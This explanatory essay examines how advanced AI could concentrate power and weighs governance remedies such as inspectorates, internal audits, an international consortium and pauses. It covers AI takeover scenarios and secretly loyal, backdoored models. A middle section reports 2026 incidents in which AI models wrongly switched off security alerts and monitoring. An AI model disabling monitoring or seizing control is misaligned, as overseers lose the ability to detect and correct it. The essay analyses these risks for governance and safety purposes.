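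Oil wealth has had very different results, even under autocrats. Drago and Laine quote a comparison by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog of Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which both earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, deaths of young children fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea they fell only from 263 to 109, while the president's small circle kept most of the money.

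Eibl and Hertog argue that some rulers of oil-rich countries share wealth largely because they fear revolt. AI could weaken that motive by helping rulers find and stop rebels, and rulers who share wealth only out of fear can stop once they feel safe.

Norway is the most encouraging case. It was a stable democracy with an honest civil service before it found oil, and its national fund is now worth more than $300,000 per person. In her interview with 80,000 Hours, Rose Hadshar gave two possible explanations for its success. Strong institutions may have protected it, in which case other established democracies might also cope with AI wealth. Or Norway may have done well because it depends less on oil than other producers do. Hadshar said oil provides roughly 30% of its government revenue, compared with 70% in the Gulf states and 90% in Equatorial Guinea. If AI eventually supplied nearly all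 revenue, every country would depend on AI far more than Norway depends on oil.

These percentages can't show whether dependence on oil causes bad government, because bad government also raises them. Suppose two countries each earn $30 billion from oil. One has a healthy economy and collects $70 billion in other taxes, so oil provides 30% of its revenue. The other has ruined its economy and collects only $3 billion in other taxes, so oil provides 91%. Misrule is part of the reason the second country depends so heavily on oil. Commenters on *The Intelligence Curse* also doubted the usual account of the resource curse, and argued that AI able to run the whole economy would be dangerous enough to make job losses a minor worry.

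### Rich without a say

If AI raises an economy's output from 100 to 5,000 while ordinary people's share falls from 60% to 5%, their income rises from 60 to 250. They are about four times as rich, but someone else directs the other 95% of the economy. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. It might look like a golden age, with less crime, less petty corruption and better public services.

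Even the material gains would be safer for some goods than for others. Medicine and entertainment might become almost free, but the supply of land is fixed. If AI companies wanted land for data centres and power plants, people with 5% of the money would be bidding against owners with 95%. In the worst case, which Kulveit and colleagues call absolute disempowerment, people could not afford food or energy even though the economy was very rich.

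Hadshar expects governments to redistribute some of the wealth. But in her scenario where voters are content under a few oligarchs, party insiders choose the candidates with the help of biased AI from the large technology companies, and voters lose control even over whether AI systems should have rights. Even if nobody were poor, she thinks this would be much worse than a future people had chosen together.

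Benefits also give the state power over the people who receive them. Today citizens fund the government and can withhold their labour. If AI companies fund the government and the government funds the citizens, only the government can threaten to stop paying. Redistribution would then protect people from poverty while making them more dependent on whoever controlled the state.

The interviewer, Zershaaneh Qureshi, objected that retired and unemployed people already have the vote, so political rights don't depend only on economic usefulness. Hadshar agreed that values matter but didn't want to rely on them alone, especially if AI wrote much of what people read and beliefs began to change quickly. Retired people's right to vote is also weak evidence about a country that needs no workers, because they live in countries that still need workers, many of whom are their children or expect to retire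 themselves.

Qureshi suggested that the loss might take a generation. Officials who grew up in a democracy might keep respecting voters out of habit, but their successors might wonder why they should listen to people who contribute nothing. People in poor countries could have less protection from the start. Rich countries give them little now, and Hadshar fears that governments might share AI wealth at home and let people starve abroad.

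### What could make the loss permanent?

People often delegate decisions without losing power permanently, because they can usually take those decisions back. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* counts disempowerment as permanent only if people also lose every realistic means of restoring their influence. People under past regimes kept some of these means, often against the regime's wishes.

| What has ended regimes | Example | How AI might help a ruler prevent it |
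|---|---|---|
| The ruler's death | Franco died in 1975, and Spain held free elections in 1977 | Lengthen the ruler's life, or have loyal AI carry out the ruler's wishes afterwards |
| Revolt | Protests and strikes brought down the shah of Iran in 1979 | Identify organisers early and do the strikers' jobs |
| Defection | Romania's army changed sides in December 1989 | Replace soldiers with AI that stays loyal |
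| Foreign rivals | Tanzania's army drove Idi Amin out of Uganda in 1979 | Help to defeat every rival, or to enforce a lasting treaty with them |

MacAskill and Moorhouse emphasise in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that a regime can't be sure its human supporters will always stay loyal, but it might be able to build AI supporters that do. They also expect AI to make very strong commitments possible. For example, two governments could sign an agreement that AI systems would keep enforcing even after both governments regretted it, and a world government's constitution might last for an extremely long time.

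If each of the four dangers in the table has a 1% chance of ending a regime in any year, the regime has about a 2% chance of lasting a century (0.99⁴⁰⁰). If AI removed every danger except foreign rivals, that chance would rise to 37% (0.99¹⁰⁰), but the chance of lasting a thousand years would be only 0.004%. Lock-in in the strict sense therefore requires a ruler to remove almost every danger, which would be much harder with two or three hostile controllers than with one. Unaccountable rule could last a century with far less protection, and the people living under it would be hardly better off than under permanent rule.

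### How many moral outlooks should shape the future?

If a few people's values might last for centuries, it matters how varied those values are. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* estimates that having between 10,000 and 1,000,000 powerholders would lead to the best future, assuming they differ from one another as much as randomly chosen people do.

The main model imagines an auction of resources in space after an intelligence explosion. Most powerholders are "easygoers", who want a pleasant life in our own galaxy and don't care about distant ones. A few "bodhisattvas" want to fill the universe with flourishing beings of many kinds. A few "rivals" want to use the same resources for something incompatible, such as endless copies of themselves. If B bodhisattvas and R rivals split the distant resources equally, the share of the possible value that the world achieves is:

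B ÷ (B + R)

In the essay's example, one person in 10,000 is a bodhisattva and one in 10,000 is a rival. With three powerholders, there will almost certainly be neither, and the distant resources go to waste. With a million powerholders, there will be about 100 of each, and the world gets about half the possible value. The last column below adds "destroyers", any one of whom would ruin everything, at an illustrative rate of one in a million.

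| Powerholders | Average share of possible value | The same, with destroyers |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.03% | 0.03% |
| 100 | 1% | 1% |
| 10,000 | 43% | 43% |
| 1,000,000 | 50% | 18% |

A larger group of powerholders could also pay for things that everybody values a little. Suppose each person values a dollar spent on some common good only a thousandth as much as a dollar spent on a private project. No one would pay for the common good on their own. But if more than 1,000 people agree to give a dollar each, they all gain, because each gets more than $1,000 of the common good, which is worth more to them than the dollar they gave up. Three rulers would make such a deal only for goods that each valued more than a third as much as their own projects.

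Disagreement may also improve people's values. A lone dictator surrounded by flatterers might never hear a serious objection. According to the essay, most of this benefit would probably come from going from one powerholder to between 10 and 100. A larger group is more likely to include someone who will defend a rare moral view that turns out to be important. But more outlooks also make conflict more likely and agreement harder.

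The precise numbers deserve little weight because nobody knows how common bodhisattvas are, and the essay's estimates range from one person in four to one in a million. The essay also measures value by the moral view that its author would endorse after reflection, which other people may not share. The model's more robust lesson is that a handful of rulers may all lack some concern that someone in a larger group would have. This is more likely if the rulers are close colleagues, because they will probably think alike.

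However, the range of moral outlooks depends more on how many people have a real say inside each controller than on the number of controllers. A democracy of 300 million people could be a single controller, while three company founders who were old friends would count as three.

### Would a human ruler be better than an AI one?

In Forethought's rough research note *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025), Tom Davidson leans towards the view that a human takeover would be worse, though people who worry about AI escaping human control often assume that any human ruler would be preferable. He argues that evolution often rewarded people for selfishness and cruelty, whereas companies train AI to be kind and honest and can watch its behaviour far more closely than society watches a person's.

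To compare a human takeover with an AI takeover, we have to compare the values of the people and AI systems that would actually seize power. Suppose we could score values, with higher scores being better, and that people average 50 with a standard deviation of 10. AI systems average 60, but we know much less about them, so their standard deviation is 30. If scores follow a bell curve and only those below 30 seize power, the people who do so average about 26 and the AI systems about 14. In this example, the AI systems that seize power have worse values than the people who do, even though AI systems overall have better values on average.

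Davidson doubts that this settles the matter. An AI might seize power because its training failed to make it respect human authority, even though its other values were good. Humans who seize power are more likely than most people to be ruthless or narcissistic. They may also be vengeful or sadistic, which seems less likely for AI. Davidson also expects an AI capable of taking over to make fewer stupid mistakes than a human ruler, although the human could avoid them by listening to AI advisers.

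The note also gives a reason to doubt its own argument. Future AI may learn mostly from automated tasks that reward it for finishing work, with little training in kindness, and might then fill the future with efficient activity that is worthless to people. Several commenters on LessWrong's version, *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*, raised this concern. One thought Davidson was right only if alignment is easy. Another argued that models trained by reward often learn goals their makers never intended, and that an AI takeover is therefore much more likely to end in human extinction.

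This commenter added that almost no competent person wants everyone dead, and that as long as people survive, their situation might improve. Someone else replied that past tyrants spared people partly because they needed them, and that a dictator who could replace everyone with more agreeable AI companions might not bother to keep many people alive. They disagreed mainly about whether a ruler would still want love, admiration or fear from real people.

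An AI takeover could be very bad even if people survived it. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* predicts that survivors would lose their power and that the future would probably be much less good. The possibility of extinction is probably the strongest reason to prefer a human ruler to an AI takeover, but it doesn't make a human ruler desirable.

In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, Bentham's Bulldog (2026) defends a different kind of AI rule, in which people deliberately hand most high-stakes decisions to well-tested AI systems that can change their values in response to moral arguments. This would avoid locking in the values of today's rulers. But before giving up control, people would have to judge whether a change in the AI's values was moral progress or a malfunction.

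### The case for a generous ruler

World output is now roughly $100 trillion a year. Giving each of eight billion people $50,000 a year would cost $400 trillion, four times that output. If AI raised output a hundredfold, the same payments would take 4% of it. A ruler could then make everyone on Earth comfortable and still keep 96% of output, so doing it would require only a little goodwill.

Windows on Theory's *All Watched Over* (2026) describes the popular image of a powerful AI that loves humanity and rules it as a benevolent dictator. It notes that Amodei has tentatively suggested an economy in which AI systems with human values decide how to distribute resources. People in such an economy could be very well off, but they would depend on somebody else's judgement of what they deserved.

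History may be a poor guide to how a secure ruler would behave. King Leopold II's agents brutalised the people of the Congo to make them collect rubber, but a ruler with robots would gain nothing from forced labour. Many dictators have killed because they feared being overthrown, or caused famines because frightened officials lied to them. A ruler with no rivals and an honest AI adviser would have neither problem. Over decades of safety, even a rather selfish person might listen to critics, reconsider and become more generous.

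However, a ruler who no longer has to fear people also has less reason to listen to them. One participant in *Alignment to Evil*, a LessWrong discussion, doubts that a dictator's concern for others would keep growing, since it could just as well shrink. The dictator might also merge with the AI instead of arguing with it, or remove the human tendency to change one's mind. The rulers would also have to win power first, so the years before they felt secure could be as violent as any in the past.

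The technology that might make a tyranny permanent could also enforce a ruler's promise, such as a fixed share of output for every person that no later ruler could cancel. People would then have a right to their share and wouldn't depend on a ruler's goodwill. But the ruler would have to make the promise while still free to refuse, and a mistake in its wording might be just as permanent.

Concentration could also prevent a kind of harm that wide access makes more likely. Suppose AI could help anyone design a weapon capable of killing most of humanity, and each person with access had a one-in-a-billion chance per year of using such a weapon. The yearly risk would be one in a million if a thousand people had access, and 63% if a billion did. Defences would improve too, but they would have to work against every such weapon.

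This is a strong argument for restricting the most dangerous abilities, but a much weaker one for letting a few people decide everything else. Companies already sell models to the public with safeguards against misuse in biology and hacking, so people can get most of AI's benefits without being able to build weapons. Voters or many governments together could set those limits. Somebody would still have to watch for hidden laboratories and data centres, and whoever ran a monitoring system good enough to find every weapon-maker could also use it to find every dissident.

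## What could keep control spread out, and at what cost?

In October 2026, Sam Altman described to OpenAI's staff three ways the race to superintelligence might end, according to The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI*. Governments could create an inspectorate like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons. The main laboratories could merge into one project modelled on CERN, the physics laboratory that European governments fund together. Or one company could get so far ahead that it "melts everyone else's GPUs", the chips its rivals need. Altman preferred the inspectorate. The News International's *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals* (2026) quotes him calling the last option "terrible".

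Each option reduces one danger but increases another. If more people can use powerful AI, it is harder for a few to seize control but easier for someone to build a weapon with it. The most promising measures share the use of AI, its supervision or its profits without handing out the models.

龙's *Altman提出AI发展的三条“终局之路”* reports that Altman said OpenAI had to choose within a year which path to promote, and that it could not give ground to competitors in the meantime. He named the merger after DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis, who had suggested something similar about a decade earlier. He named the last option after Eliezer Yudkowsky. In this option, the first company with self-improving AI uses its new wealth to deprive every other developer of compute. This would end the race and stop anyone else from releasing a dangerous model, but only by creating the single controller that the other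 two options try to avoid or restrain.

### An inspectorate for AI

Altman and two OpenAI colleagues first proposed an IAEA for superintelligence in May 2023. The agency would inspect systems, require audits and track compute and energy use. Huxiu's *Sam Altman内部讨论超级智能治理三条路径 并称OpenAI不能主动失去竞争优势* (2026) describes a version in which developers could keep doing research, but a model that reached a certain level of ability would have to pass an inspection and meet safety requirements.

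Inspections would mainly guard against a secret breakout. They would also let several developers keep operating, because inspectors don't need to own any AI. But finding data centres is easier than working out what they are being used for. Inspectors can count chips, but they may struggle to tell whether those chips are serving customers or training a forbidden model. They could also miss a stolen model, which fits on a few disks.

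The nuclear precedent is also discouraging. The IAEA cannot force a country to comply. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the treaty that required inspections, and it tested a bomb in 2006. And the inspections fall mostly on countries without nuclear weapons, while the treaty recognises five states that have them. An AI inspectorate built the same way would leave the leading countries alone and stop everyone else from catching up. To keep control spread out, it would have to inspect the United States and China most closely, which are the countries best able to refuse.

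A national regulator would be easier to set up. Anthropic has sent members of Congress a draft bill that would let the Commerce Department halt the training or use of a model that might cause more than $1 billion in losses, or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. The bill would also require laboratories to undergo at least two independent safety assessments a year. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, among others, object that such rules would burden new developers and amount to regulatory capture, in which established companies shape regulation to suit themselves.

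Fixed compliance costs weigh more heavily on small companies. If compliance cost $50 million a year, it would take 0.1% of the revenue of a company that earned $50 billion, and half the revenue of one that earned $100 million. Lawmakers could exempt developers with little compute. It would be harder to stop a president who had the power to halt training from using it against a laboratory that had refused some other demand.

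### Rules and audits inside laboratories

An outside inspector might never notice if a chief executive gave the company's models a secret loyalty. Davidson and colleagues therefore also recommend safeguards inside the laboratory. Developers would train AI systems to follow the law and to refuse to help anyone plant a secret loyalty or bypass security. They would publish these rules and write similar ones into their contracts with governments.

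Auditors would look for hidden goals. Testing the finished model might not reveal them, so the auditors would also need its training data, and ideally the training code and a record of every change to it. Different teams would control different stages of development, so that nobody could tamper with the whole process alone. After training, the laboratory would compute a digital fingerprint of the model and keep copies in several places. If anyone later altered the model, the fingerprint would no longer match, but this check would not detect a hidden loyalty introduced during training.

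The security has to work against the company's most senior executives, who can usually demand access to anything. It also has to allow for ordinary research. Staff retrain models constantly, and any retraining could remove a model's rules. People who study secret loyalties have to plant some in models to learn how to find them. Davidson and colleagues suggest allowing such work by default, recording it for later review, and requiring more people to approve projects that use a lot of compute.

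AI would probably do much of the reviewing, which adds a weakness. Huxiu describes two incidents in October 2026 in which OpenAI's models wrongly switched off security alerts and monitoring while helping to repair systems. Human whistleblowers are a second safeguard, but an uncertain one. According to 龙, some OpenAI employees privately doubted the company's commitment to safety after it dismissed three safety researchers for what it called improper sharing of information with outside organisations.

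Someone also has to interpret the rules for AI. If AI systems follow the intentions of whoever wrote the rules, the writer gains a power that nobody else can see. If they defer to a committee, the committee could order a coup and they would obey, whereas soldiers today would probably ignore a supreme court that declared itself the government. AI systems could interpret the text for themselves, but they might act on a loophole that nobody foresaw. Davidson and colleagues have no complete answer, and mainly recommend a very large effort to test strange cases in advance.

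One proposal is for armed forces to buy AI from several suppliers. Suppose each supplier independently has a 5% chance of having built a secret loyalty into its AI.

| Suppliers with equal shares | Chance that at least one is compromised | Chance that most of the force is compromised |
|---|---|---|
| One | 5% | 5% |
| Three | 14% | 0.7% |

Using three suppliers for a military force is much safer than using one if the loyal part of the force would stop the rest. But if a third of the force could seize the capital unopposed, three suppliers would be more dangerous than one, because compromising any of them could be enough. The suppliers also have to use AI from different projects, because otherwise a single project could compromise them all. Davidson and colleagues would add a human-controlled off-switch that works even if the AI doesn't cooperate.

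A determined leader could remove many of these safeguards. Contracts are harder to remove because a government cannot rewrite a supplier's terms by itself, but it can punish the supplier for them, as the Pentagon did with Anthropic. A leader also has less of an excuse to scrap safeguards that hardly slow anyone's work. Davidson and colleagues think many people would try to seize power only if an easy opportunity came up. That is a guess about motives, but if it is right, even modest obstacles might prevent most attempts.

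### Sharing the use of a model

When a dangerous ability, such as designing weapons, could be leaked to terrorists or used in a coup, the safest number of groups to have access is often more than one but far fewer than everybody. As an invented example, suppose each group with access has a 0.1% chance per year of leaking the ability to a terrorist. Suppose also that the yearly chance of a coup is 2% when one group has access, and halves with each additional group because the others can resist. The combined yearly risk is then 2.1% with one group, 0.6% with five and almost 10% with a hundred.

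Davidson and colleagues recommend different arrangements for different abilities.

| Ability | Who should have access |
|---|---|
| Strategy and general intellectual work | The public, where possible |
| Hacking | First the people who secure vital systems, then others |
| AI research | Staff from several teams, auditors and public testing institutes |
| Weapons development | A few users, under the supervision of several government bodies |

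A company can let people use a model while keeping the weights on its own servers. It can then refuse dangerous requests, record who asked for what, and withdraw access from anyone who misuses the model. It can't do any of this once people have downloaded the weights.

However, the host can still cut everyone off. Equal access on paper may also be very unequal in practice, because a legislator who can run ten copies of a model has less power than an executive who can run ten million. Davidson and colleagues want trusted outsiders to get the same level of access as the head of state and the company's executives. These outsiders would include auditors, legislators from more than one party and officials from friendly countries. Where an ability is too dangerous to share even with them, they should at least see records of how others use it.

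This differs from giving early access only to "the government". A president's appointees and the opposition in Congress have different reasons to look for a plot, and informing only the president's side may help the person who most needs to be restrained.

*Plural AI Can Make Us Safer* (Naam, 2026) argues that defending critical infrastructure requires broad access to AI. A hospital can't find security flaws in its own software with a model that only a few companies may use. The argument is strongest for abilities that help defenders at least as much as attackers. It is weaker for biological weapons, because defenders might need months to make and distribute a vaccine.

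### Open weights and antitrust law

Open-weight release is the surest protection against a host cutting off people's access, because nobody can recall a downloaded model. For the same reason, a release can't be undone if the model turns out to be dangerous. A government could reduce the danger by requiring companies to release their models only after a delay, which would give defenders time to prepare.

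How well open weights would limit concentration depends on the speed of progress. If released models are six months behind the frontier, roughly the gap in autumn 2026, the leader's AI would be 1.4 times as able as the best downloadable model if ability doubles every year, and 64 times as able if it doubles every month. Open weights would therefore help least in the intelligence explosion that people fear would produce a single winner. Their users would also need compute.

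Antitrust law works on companies instead of models. Courts can block mergers and exclusive deals, and might stop a cloud company from starving a rival laboratory of chips. US guidelines presume that a merger is harmful if it adds more than 100 points to the Herfindahl–Hirschman index of a market already above 1,800. The five leading American developers' compute gives an index of 2,219. If the two smallest, Meta and SpaceXAI, merged, they would add:

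2 × 16.3 × 10.0 = 326

Any merger among the five would exceed the limit if regulators treated them as the entire market. The CERN option would probably need a special exemption from Congress.

Antitrust law generally doesn't punish a company for winning customers with a better product, so it wouldn't stop a lead that came from better research. It is also slow. The US government sued Google over its search monopoly in October 2020, and the court ordered remedies in September 2025. Antitrust law can get in the way of safety too, because an agreement between competitors to slow development may look like a cartel. Governments could permit such agreements, as long as officials took part and the companies couldn't use them to fix prices.

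### One Western project or several?

The merger Altman described would reduce racing between the participating companies. *Should there be just one western AGI project?*, a rough research note from Forethought, doubts that it would do much more. Regulation could also restrain a race between several companies, and the effect on the race with China could go either way. Pooling all American compute might lengthen the US lead and leave more time for caution. But China might respond by pooling its own compute, and a large government project might be slow and bureaucratic. If politicians had justified the merger as a way to beat China, they would find it harder to pause at the critical moment.

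The effect on security is just as uncertain. A single merged project would have fewer systems to defend and could get more help from intelligence agencies. It would also be a more valuable target, so foreign spies would try harder to infiltrate it and might start earlier. Merging might stop terrorists, but not China, from getting the models.

A single project would have a clearer effect on power. No rival would be left to expose its misconduct or force it to sell its best models. The president could also supervise one project much more closely than five, so the government and the project would become less independent of each other. Auditors would struggle to find a secret loyalty in the project's models, because the only people who knew enough to find it would work for the project, and the AI systems they used for the search might share that loyalty.

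Safeguards for a merged project could include letting many companies adapt its models and compete to sell them, and legally forbidding the project to lobby or invest in the media. But a company in a competitive market has to sell good products to survive, whereas a monopoly sells widely only as long as its rules require it to. The Forethought note raises the question of what would stop the project from ignoring those rules once it had enormous power, and reports finding no plan that answers it. The note tentatively concludes that a merger would do more harm than good, and argues against being very confident of the opposite.

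If a merger happens anyway, Davidson and colleagues would prefer a partnership with private companies to nationalisation. They would also want courts, legislative committees and preferably allied countries to supervise it.

### An international consortium

Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* describes a merger under several governments. It is modelled on Intelsat, through which many countries jointly owned a network of communications satellites. The consortium's founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus four countries essential to the chip industry (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany). They would hire one or more companies to build AGI. Other countries, including China, could buy shares. Nobody in a member country could train a model with more than 10²⁷ operations without the consortium's permission.

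The consortium would hold at least a temporary monopoly, so that it could slow down during an intelligence explosion without being overtaken by a rival. Its members would divide the shares like this.

| Shareholder | Share |
|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| The eight other founders together | 15% |
| All countries that keep the rules | 10% |
| Later investors | 23% |

The United States could win every ordinary vote alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model or what values to give it, would need two thirds of the votes. The nine founders together have 67%, which is barely enough. But companies that buy shares get no votes. If companies bought the whole 23%, and only voting shares counted, the American share would be:

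52 ÷ 77 = 67.5%

The United States could then also make major decisions alone. The proposal's summary rules this out by also requiring the consent of two thirds of the founding members. The draft treaty at the end omits that condition, and an omission that small could give one country control of a shared project.

Physical safeguards might matter more than votes. Half of the compute would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches for the data centres. The consortium would encrypt the model's weights and give each founding country part of the key, for example through Shamir's secret sharing.

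To let any two members unlock the model together, the method hides the key as the height of a straight line at x = 0. Suppose the key is 7 and the line is y = 7 + 3x. One member gets the point (1, 10), another gets (2, 13) and a third gets (3, 16). Any two of these points determine the line and reveal the 7, but one point isn't enough because infinitely many lines pass through it. A curve with more terms takes more points to determine, so nine founders could choose one that requires any six of them to unlock the model. This protects a stored model well, but the members have to unlock it to run it, and whoever operates the data centre might then copy it unless the chips keep the weights hidden.

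Governments could also use kill switches by mistake or in a quarrel. If each of nine governments had a 2% chance a year of doing so, at least one would do it in about 17% of years. Forethought suspects that the United States might refuse to give others this power over its data centres. Instead, each founder could own some of the chips and be able to destroy only those.

The United States would have some reason to join, because its partners could guarantee it chips and skilled staff or threaten to withhold them. Forethought tentatively favours the plan, but worries that it could be bureaucratic and could concentrate more power than well-regulated private companies would. The note's author has since become more hesitant, partly because ordinary commercial incentives now seem more likely to solve alignment.

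The plan would also reserve 10% of the consortium's profits for countries that keep the rules, with half split equally among them and half divided by population. If the consortium made $10 trillion a year in profit, about a tenth of today's world output, and every country qualified, they would share $1 trillion, an average of $125 per person. Paying everyone $50,000 a year from the same 10% would take annual profits of $4,000 trillion, about 40 times today's world output.

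Profit sharing does not spread dangerous abilities, and it gives outsiders less reason to steal models or race. But a shareholder without votes has no say in what the AI does. In October, The News International reported that Anthropic had pledged 5% of its shares to a public benefit fund. A fund like this could make many people better off without giving them control over the company.

### Limits and pauses

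*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) describes the limits that Altman and Brockman proposed on November 30. Laboratories would pass each limit only after putting safeguards in place. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity as the measure. A model with a perplexity of 8 is, on average, as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it had to choose among eight equally likely ones. Lower perplexity means better prediction.

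Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on December 4 that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. A company could stop improving its model's predictions at the limit and put its compute into reinforcement learning, which perplexity doesn't capture. Kaplan expected the limit to push laboratories to do this. He also offered to work with OpenAI, so the two companies disagree more about the measure than about whether to have one.

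A common ceiling on AI capabilities would make the leading companies more equal, because the followers would soon reach it too. A pause that froze every company at its current level would instead preserve the leader's advantage for as long as the pause lasted. In both cases, the company with the most chips could still run the most copies of its AI, and if everyone kept building data centres during a pause, that company could move fastest when the pause ended.

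A pause or ban would prevent anyone from gaining control through a more powerful model, and it would give auditors and legislators time to catch up. It would also delay new medicines and other benefits that better AI might bring, and somebody would have to enforce it at home and abroad for years. In Cheeky Pint's *Why Sam Altman is against a single superintelligence*, an interview from October 2026, Altman admitted that the industry had explained itself badly, and that people hear it describe a technology so dangerous that it needs "a crazy surveillance state". Counting chips in large data centres requires much less surveillance than reading everyone's messages. But as algorithms improve, a dangerous model will need fewer chips, and inspectors will have to check smaller and smaller computers.

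A ban that exempted the armed forces would be worse than none for this purpose, because it would give them exclusive access.

### What companies and governments have promised

The White House Accord of September 29, 2026 is the main American commitment. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that it includes independent audits and that President Trump planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* describes four layers of controls and says federal legislation might follow. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms more critically as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

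A federal task force oversees the Accord and adopted its charter in October, according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines the task force agreed on December 3 with the six signatories: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. By December 31 each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027 it is to have minimum standards for those controls, and it will aim to have an independent board committee review its compliance. The auditors have no deadline to finish. Microsoft and Amazon, two of the largest owners of compute, are not among the signatories.

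The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the purpose of the controls as ensuring that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". An auditor with that task would look for AI that disobeys the company, but would not check whether it is secretly loyal to one executive. The same auditors could look for secret loyalties if their contracts required it.

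The government also tests some models before release. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* reports that a draft of the June executive order would have given officials 90 days with each model, and that the final version cut this to 30 after the industry objected. Participation is formally voluntary. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported in November that officials would not disclose details, so outsiders can't tell how thorough the tests are or whether all companies get the same treatment. Testing before release would also miss any model that a company never releases.

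International promises are even weaker. Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on November 9. It sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, and the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign (The Next Web, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*, November 2026). Two weeks later, UN secretary-general António Guterres asked countries to agree on a global framework within a year (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, November 2026).

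OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are planning a Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which they hope to launch by early 2027. It would support independent assessors who work inside each laboratory, but the companies disagree about whether it should test models itself or leave testing to others.

| Commitment or proposal | Who checks compliance |
|---|---|
| White House Accord | An auditor that the company hires, and a committee of its own board |
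| US testing before release | Federal officials, who have not published details |
| OpenAI's proposed limits | Nobody yet, because the laboratories have not agreed on any |
| Paris Call | Outside testers, "where appropriate" |
| UN framework | Independent overseers, if countries agree to create them |
| Standards Authority | Assessors inside each laboratory, with testing still in dispute |

None of these arrangements yet empowers a body independent of both the companies and the president to stop a leading laboratory. Courts can rule on disputes brought to them, but they don't inspect models.

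### After a lead has grown

In RAND's simulations, a follower that restricted supplies to the leader had more success if it began early. Most of the policies here would probably also work better if started early, though for different reasons.

| Measure | Does it still work once the lead is large? | Could it concentrate power? |
|---|---|---|
| Rules and audits | Less well, because the leader's AI may fool the auditors | Yes, if one body interprets the rules for all AI |
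| Shared use | Only while the leader needs its users or the law can compel it | Yes, if there is one host |
| Open weights | Hardly, because the released models are too weak | Very little |
| Antitrust law | Hardly, because cases take years | Very little |
| One merged project | Yes, it can use its lead to be careful | Yes, more than any other policy |
| Consortium | Yes, if members already hold chips and parts of the key | Yes, if one member controls the votes |
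| Inspections, limits and pauses | Yes, while inspectors can find the chips and someone can punish cheating | Yes, if the enforcer exempts itself |
| Profit sharing | Only if others can enforce it | Very little, but it spreads no control |

The measures that last longest give other people something the leader can't quickly replace. A company with far better AI might find a way round a contract or outwit an auditor within days. It would need much longer to replace data centres in other countries, or factories that only ASML and TSMC know how to run. But these measures work only if they are in place before the leader can do without its partners.

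Most measures that can restrain a powerful leader need a powerful enforcer. An inspectorate that can shut down any data centre in the world could favour one country, and a licensing office could ruin one party's donors. Dividing the enforcer's powers reduces this danger. One body could find violations, another could decide on penalties, and several countries could carry them out. But each division gives someone another chance to delay or block action, which could be disastrous if the leader were only weeks from an overwhelming advantage.

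Davidson and colleagues hope that leaders will accept limits because none of them knows who will be in a position to seize power. A company that expects to come second has good reason to want the winner to be inspected. The leading companies overtook one another so often in 2026 that each could easily imagine losing. A company that was sure of winning would have much less reason to accept limits.
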